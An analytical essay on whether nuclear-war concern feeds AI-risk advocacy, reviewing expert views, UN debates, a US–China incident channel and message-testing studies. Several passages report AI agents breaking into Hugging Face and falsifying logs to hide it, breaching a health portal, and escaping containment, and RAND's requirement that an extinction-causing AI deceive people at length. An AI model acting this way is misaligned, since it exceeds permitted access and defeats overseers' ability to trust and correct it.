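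### Specialists who are not persuaded

LaRoche and Panda criticised the comparison at more length in *Foreign Affairs* the month before. According to an extract in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026* (2026), they fault the people who run AI companies for starting with nuclear institutions and then trying to fit AI into them. The designers of those institutions started with the bomb as it was and worked out what might contain it. LaRoche and Panda believe the AI leaders' approach hides both how fragile the nuclear institutions are and "what makes AI so unique and dangerous".

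They reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons but still consider AI dangerous. Panda would probably tell a pollster that AI is not like nuclear weapons, yet he thinks his own field can offer practical help. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), which he wrote with a co-author, advises people who want to verify limits on AI to start the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and to avoid planning only for the worst case. It also proposes that experts exchange ideas on verification.

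*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter, the slow famine that soot could cause, as a better parallel than the sudden destruction of an attack.

Nuclear history can also make officials want to go faster. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, recounts that a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to race to advanced AI, and that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. These officials concluded from nuclear history that the United States should develop advanced AI first. Many people in Washington remember the bomb as a success, which may surprise advocates who assume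 it reminds everyone of danger.

Many nuclear specialists see AI mainly as a new part of the old problem of nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired American general, is one example. His article for the Arms Control Association, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), is about keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed on in November 2024. A person can work hard on that problem while thinking that an AI takeover is fantasy, because the danger still comes from nuclear weapons.

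Some researchers doubt that either nuclear war or AI would cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, which became famous for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. They examined how an AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or gases that heat the planet. They concluded that this would be extremely hard, though they could not rule it out, and they doubted that even a war using every warhead would kill everyone. They found that the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary machinery, deceive people for a long time, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it.

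Some of the people most worried about AI agree with RAND about nuclear war. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that now focuses on AI, has put the chance that nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe at less than 0.01%, and the chance that it does so indirectly at about ten times that. Partly because of these low figures, which are close to Ord's, the charity recommends AI ahead of nuclear weapons to people choosing a career.

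Critics within existential risk research have questioned whether the hazards belong together. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the field relied on a narrow set of moral and technological assumptions, and on a few donors who shared them. They wanted more attention to how hazards interact and to what makes societies vulnerable. Treating nuclear weapons and AI as one field could also give nuclear experts' opinions about AI more authority than they deserve, since someone who has spent thirty years counting warheads may know very little about how engineers train an AI system.

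Ideas have certainly spread from nuclear weapons to AI more widely than people have. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain for ideas about governing AI. But a political scientist can borrow the idea of an inspectorate from the IAEA without ever having worried about nuclear war.

### The people a history leaves out

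This history includes Joy, Rees and Kissinger because they took an interest in newer hazards. It leaves out a nuclear physicist who heard about AI risk in 2015, was not worried, and went back to work on warhead safety, or an arms control lawyer who retired. A history of only the people who moved will always make it seem that concern carries over easily.

The share of prominent people in AI risk who once worked on nuclear weapons doesn't show whether nuclear specialists were more likely than others to move, unless we also know how many specialists there were in each group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a historian lists 30 prominent people in AI risk and finds that 10 of them once worked on nuclear weapons. If there were 2,000 nuclear specialists in all, 0.5% of them moved. If the other 20 people on the list came from a pool of 4,000 specialists in trade, health and similar fields,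 0.5% of those moved as well, and a nuclear background made no difference. If the other 20 came from a pool of 20,000, the rate was 0.1%, and nuclear specialists were five times as likely to move.

Age adds to the difficulty, because almost every American who held high office in foreign policy during the Cold War had to deal with nuclear weapons. Those who later take up AI will have that experience whether or not it influenced their interest in AI.

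It would be better to choose a group for some other reason and then see what all its members did. One small group of this kind is Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn, former senior American officials or legislators who published an essay in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2007 calling for a world free of nuclear weapons. Kissinger later wrote books about AI. Shultz led a project at Stanford's Hoover Institution on new technologies, including AI, before his death in 2021. Perry mostly kept campaigning about nuclear weapons, and Nunn's organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, concentrated on nuclear and biological dangers.

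That makes two of the four statesmen, or one and a half, which is very weak evidence without a similar group who had not campaigned against nuclear weapons. Even the count is easy to get wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology, whose staff wrote *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) about the US–China talks on AI, has a Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability. A historian who saw that name on the institute's website, next to its work on AI, might well count Perry by mistake among those who moved.

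A larger version would not be hard to carry out. Researchers could count how many of the scientists who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2017 letter on the nuclear ban later signed a statement about AI, and compare them with scientists of the same age and discipline who had not signed the letter. Nobody seems to have done this.

### What AI itself did

Developments in AI may have attracted attention on their own, without any carry-over from concern about nuclear war. If so, elite interest in AI should rise after those developments, whether or not nuclear war has been in the news.

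The timing mostly fits this explanation. Kissinger became interested in AI because of a program that played Go. The wave of letters and statements about AI came in the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, rather than after the invasion of Ukraine a year earlier. Sam Altman proposed an AI version of the IAEA that same spring.

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

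Politicians cited these incidents as their reason for acting. On 22 September, 20 countries issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly that described AI systems getting round safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the countries wanted member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Arms controllers use similar terms, but the passages Karadeglija quotes do not mention nuclear weapons. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had also talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, the international body for financial regulators that he used to chair, so he may have had the banking crisis of 2008 in mind as a precedent.

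LaRoche and Panda doubt that the incidents can by themselves hold politicians' attention or produce the sustained pressure that lasting oversight would need. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of their article, reports their view that the consequences are still unclear and remote from most people's lives, and that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. If they are right, the nuclear comparison may still help keep attention on the subject between accidents.

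The two explanations could also both be true. An official who spent the 1980s worrying about false alarms may have been more concerned by the Hugging Face attack than a colleague who had worked on farm subsidies. In that case, the attack caught the attention of both, and nuclear experience affected how one of them reacted. Detecting this would have required surveying both kinds of officials before and after July 2026.

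### Who mentioned nuclear weapons at the United Nations

When the UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025, speakers brought up nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, quotes the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, recalling that nuclear weapons were the UN's central concern at its founding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named nuclear arms control and aviation safety as cases in which countries had agreed on rules for a dangerous technology, according to Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025).

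France called another Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, and this time the speakers had incidents to describe. Yoshua Bengio began with AI agents that had escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* mentions only one nuclear technology, nuclear energy, which he lists with medicine and aviation as something governments license. He also told the Council that humanity had found the courage to manage catastrophic risks before. His listeners may have thought of nuclear weapons, but he gave no example.

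Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also addressed the Council. None of them mentioned nuclear weapons in the remarks reported in Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* and dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Amodei asked for narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Delangue, whose company was the target of the July attack, argued against "fear-based narratives" and said the greatest danger was that only a few would have powerful AI. Altman came closest to citing a nuclear precedent when he spoke of rival countries that had come together "in the face of a powerful new technology".

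The omission is striking because two of them use the comparison elsewhere. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Altman had called for a body like the IAEA in February, at a summit in New Delhi. According to Digi24, Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, one of the Manhattan Project's scientists. Perhaps people compare AI to nuclear weapons when they have few examples from AI itself, and need the comparison less once they have more. Two meetings with different speakers are weak evidence for this, but it would explain why the comparison was so popular in 2023.

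Donald Trump instead compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, telling the General Assembly that AI would be "bigger" and that he would not stifle it.

### The US–China incident channel

Two days after the Council met, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Journalists quickly compared it to the Cold War hotline. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* used the phrase "red telephone", and the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) used "nuclear-hotline-style". The second article quotes both governments' descriptions of the channel, and neither description mentions nuclear weapons. The proposal came out of talks in New York between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, neither of whom is an arms control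 official.

The experts who had been recommending such a channel were much more open about where the idea came from. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, describes proposals that two participants published shortly before the summit. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a rule against letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems. They feared that one country might mistake a malfunction for an attack and have only minutes to respond, as people have long feared with missiles.

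The nuclear precedent probably reached the governments through advisers who knew it well, but the incidents of that summer seem to have made the governments ready to listen. Sisson and Jiang's dialogue had been going for seven years by then, so if experience of nuclear weapons had been enough to produce an agreement, it could have done so earlier.

A 1971 agreement is a closer precedent for the AI channel than the 1963 hotline, which let leaders send each other messages about anything. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel would do much the same for systems that act without orders. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The negotiators of 1971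 did not have this problem, because every warhead already belonged to a government.

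## What the evidence implies for advocates

An advocate who hopes to turn concern about nuclear war into concern about AI could try three approaches. She could find people who already worry about nuclear war and talk to them about AI. She could try to make more people afraid of nuclear war, in the hope that the fear spreads to AI. Or she could compare AI with nuclear weapons when talking to a general audience.

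| Strategy | What has to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seek out people who worry about nuclear war | They respond to the case for AI risk more often than other people do, for whatever reason | Forecasters who feared one hazard tended to fear the other, but a British survey found no clear link |
| Raise fear of nuclear war | The new fear causes concern about AI and lasts long enough to matter | No direct test, and mixed results from other hazards |
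| Compare AI with nuclear weapons | A message works better with the comparison than without it | People often judge new hazards by familiar ones, but nobody seems to have tested this comparison alone |

Seeking out worried people doesn't require any concern to carry over, since it hardly matters to the advocate why they listen.

Raising fear of nuclear war to increase concern about AI depends on the least supported assumption. *The Day After* made people think more about nuclear war for a few weeks without changing their views on nuclear weapons, so it seems optimistic to expect a similar film to change their views on AI. The strategy is also indirect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign raised worry about nuclear war by ten points on a 100-point scale and a fifth of the increase carried over to AI. Worry about AI would rise by two points, so an equally expensive campaign about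 AI would do better if it raised that worry by more than two points.

### What messages about AI achieve

Messages about the danger from AI change what people believe, at least immediately afterward. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered questions, read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and then answered again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it to the list, though this varied from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

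These surveys had no comparison group. Someone who watches a video about AI killing everyone and then sees the same question again can easily guess which way the researchers expect her answer to move. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its American users are more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute article on superintelligence. That study asked people how much their concern had changed, which makes it even easier for them to give the expected answer.

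For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna avoided much of this problem by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read nothing, and the others each read a different article about how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening, another was hopeful about efforts to reduce the danger, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of those who had read nothing. The article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

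All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful one, but its lead over the other two could easily have been chance. Its readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible than the frightening one. But people who felt more fear also supported regulation more, so these results don't show that advocates should avoid frightening people. There was only one article for each mood, and the articles may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

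Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common objection that talking about extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. In three experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. The headlines were about existential risk, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

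Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which remained higher than concern about extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the drop in the second experiment was probably due to chance.

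### Why extinction came last in one test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises advocates not to talk about extinction, although the evidence so far would encourage them to. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It aimed to find out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

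The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The Existential Risk Observatory, like Hoes and Gilardi, asked what people believed, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make them act. Someone may come to believe that AI could kill everyone and still be more willing to write to their representative about the chatbot their daughter uses.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Oxford experiment also measured support for policies, and messages about catastrophe raised it. They also made people slightly more likely to say that they would read about the risks or discuss them. I think a bigger reason is that the studies made different comparisons. The Oxford experiment compared reading a message with reading nothing, while the test by Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with one another, so one theme had to come last even if all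 six worked.

Suppose that 5% of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 8% after a message about extinction, 11% after one about children and 12% after one about jobs. With these invented figures, both results would hold, because the message about extinction would beat no message and lose to the other two. An advocate who can use only one message should then choose the one about jobs, provided that the petition asks for something that would also reduce the risk of extinction.

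Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this condition. They argue that concern about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. But they accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Respondents in that test also had to judge what would move them, which people do not always know, and none of them had to sign anything.

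They attribute the weakness of the extinction theme partly to people avoiding thoughts of death and finding it hard to engage with dangers outside their experience. One of their examples is swarms of nanomachines taking a person apart molecule by molecule, so adding nanotechnology to a warning about AI would probably make the warning harder to relate to. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

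The campaign against nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since it drew huge crowds with a message about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that millions of people in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This seems right, and it suggests that comparing AI to nuclear weapons could give people an image of the danger that they now lack, though the image may mean less to someone born in 2000.

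### An incident may do more than a comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of mentioning nuclear weapons. The closest is a small part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), in which people read extracts from three articles on the dangers of AI, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 97 people included in the analysis became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is advocates' main concern. The passage about nuclear weapons was only one of many, so it may have contributed nothing to these changes.

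Since the summer of 2026, advocates have had another way to make the danger believable, which is to cite an actual attack by AI agents. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, they heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, new groups heard instead about the AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not known about the attack, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

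The firm rewrote other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. The firm also published no figures for the size of the groups or of the effect. Still, the result is a reason to try describing something AI has done before comparing AI with a bomb. The July groups also supported the six proposed policies, such as a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates seeking support for a particular law may therefore not need to convince people about extinction first.

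### Choosing an audience

Whether advocates should begin with people who fear nuclear war depends on how much more receptive those people are and how much it costs to reach them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a share *p* = 10% of the public would join an AI campaign after hearing the argument, and that a share *q* = 30% worry a lot about nuclear war. Let *r* be the correlation between worrying a lot about nuclear war and being willing to join.

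For two yes-or-no traits like these, the share of people who have both is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Dividing by *q* gives the share of people worried about nuclear war who would join:

*p* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*) ≈ 0.10 + 0.46*r*

The advocate spends $2 to put her argument to each member of the general public, so each recruit costs her $20. The table shows the cost per recruit from the nuclear-worried audience if reaching each person costs $2, $3 or $6.

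| Correlation | Share who would join | Cost per recruit at $2 | At $3 | At $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $20 | $30 | $60 |
| 0.1 | 15% | $14 | $21 | $41 |
| 0.2 | 19% | $10 | $16 | $31 |
| 0.3 | 24% | $8 | $13 | $25 |

If a peace group lets an advocate speak at its meetings, and reaching its members costs no more than reaching anyone else, she should accept even if the correlation is small. If she has to pay $3 per person for a mailing list, the list is worthwhile only if the correlation is above about 0.11. At $6 per person, the correlation would have to be about 0.44, which seems unlikely.

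Nobody has measured this correlation. Neither the forecasting tournament nor the British survey tested how ordinary people respond to an argument about AI. I guess that the correlation is between 0 and 0.2, and the answer at $3 per person depends on where in that range it falls.

The advocate could find out by approaching 500 people from each audience, which would cost $2,500 at $2 a head for one audience and $3 for the other. If 10% of one group and 19% of the other joined, she could be confident that the difference was real. A difference between 10% and 15% would be only just detectable.

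She should count only new recruits, because some people who fear nuclear war may already campaign about AI. Suppose the correlation is 0.2, so that 19% of the nuclear-worried audience would support her, but this includes 8% of the audience who already belong to an AI group. Suppose also that nobody else in the population belongs to one. A new recruit would then cost about $27 from the mailing list and $26 from the general public, so the list would no longer be cheaper. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares also found that people who already knew more about AI risk changed their estimates less (a correlation of −0.38).

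One experienced organiser may be worth several people who only sign a petition. In surveys of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group called "World Guardians", who tend to be older, well off and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry about the wider world, and 57% worry about AI making decisions in war. They seem similar to the woman who collected signatures for the nuclear freeze, but the description of the group does not mention nuclear weapons.

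In the message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to an interest in security. Advocates who assume that only peace campaigners worry about nuclear war would overlook these people, who may also want something quite different from a freeze.

### What a joint campaign could cost

Nuclear history could lead the public to favor an arms race, as it did the American officials who wanted a new Manhattan Project. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. Contrary to their expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. Each additional point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, after adjustment for how much benefit people saw in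 AI, how hawkish they were and other differences.

The link is small, and it does not show that warnings cause people to support military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear what other countries will build and want their own country to keep up. Others may think AI is powerful, which would raise their scores on both sets of questions. The risk questions also covered job losses and political manipulation, so the result is not specifically about extinction.

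Other evidence on this is mixed. The Existential Risk Observatory found no rise in support for military involvement in AI after people had read or watched its material. But *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal experiment in which 38% of the people who read about an imagined national security crisis authorised a military strike. Their advisers in the story had unanimously recommended one, which must have influenced some of them. The same people put the chance that the United States and China would agree not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons at 48%, compared with 39% among people who had not read the story. A frightening scenario may therefore make both force and agreement seem more likely.

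Nuclear history includes treaties as well as bombs, and advocates can choose which to talk about. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. An advocate who uses the nuclear comparison should probably mention such an agreement right away, before her audience thinks of the Manhattan Project.

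**Fatalism.** People who feel helpless about nuclear war may not want to hear about another way the world might end. Surveys in the 1980s found that some people were fatalistic and perhaps numb, and an AI campaign that uses the imagery of nuclear war might provoke the same reactions. The Oxford experiment suggests that proposing credible regulation could help, since readers who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it. But a list of policies will not reassure everybody. In the focus groups, one woman asked who was regulating the regulators, and some liberals doubted that governments would enforce the rules competently or that companies would obey them.

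AI can draw attention away from nuclear disarmament, because peace groups have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Advocates can respond to this concern by citing Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants could take in a new danger without losing concern for existing ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi argues that public debate about present and long-term risks "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

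But both sets of risks in those experiments came from AI, and the experiments measured individuals' opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Those are what a disarmament group stands to lose. If a donor gives the group extra money to work on AI, it may lose nothing. But if its two researchers have to cover AI as well as warheads, they have less time for warheads, even if the group's members are as worried about nuclear war as ever.

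A listener who finds the comparison with nuclear weapons absurd may stop trusting whoever made it. In the Oxford experiment, the frightening article was less credible than the others, which offset some of its effect on perceived risk. People may also object that AI does not belong beside nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement in an earlier poll and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities were more important, often climate change. That group is only about 9% of the public, but some of them may be people a peace group relies on.

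Nuclear campaigners risk more than AI advocates by linking the two causes, because very few people deny that nuclear weapons are dangerous. If a nuclear campaign's newsletter starts warning about superintelligence, a supporter who thinks that is science fiction may read its next article about missiles more sceptically.

### What people in the nuclear field say

Nuclear campaigners and specialists disagree about joining forces with AI campaigners. Even CISAC, which objects to equating AI with a nuclear attack, accepts that advances in AI require urgent policy responses. A joint campaign that does not rely on the comparison may therefore be possible.

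*Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) called for a moratorium on self-improving general AI until effective regulation was in place. Members of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, helped to write it. For an advocate approaching peace groups, the paper is more useful than another poll, because it shows them that people from their own movement have taken up the subject.

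Other peace organisations came to AI through their work on weapons. The Dutch group PAX and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom have worked with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and with Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for limits on weapons that choose their own targets. Their members might well agree to a joint campaign to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, since it would serve an aim they already have.

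Such a campaign would have broad appeal too. In all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, the least popular military use of AI was a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. But people who want a human to make the decision to kill may not object to a company building an AI cleverer than any human, as long as the army does not arm it. An advocate who won that campaign might still have to persuade people from scratch that humans could lose control of AI.
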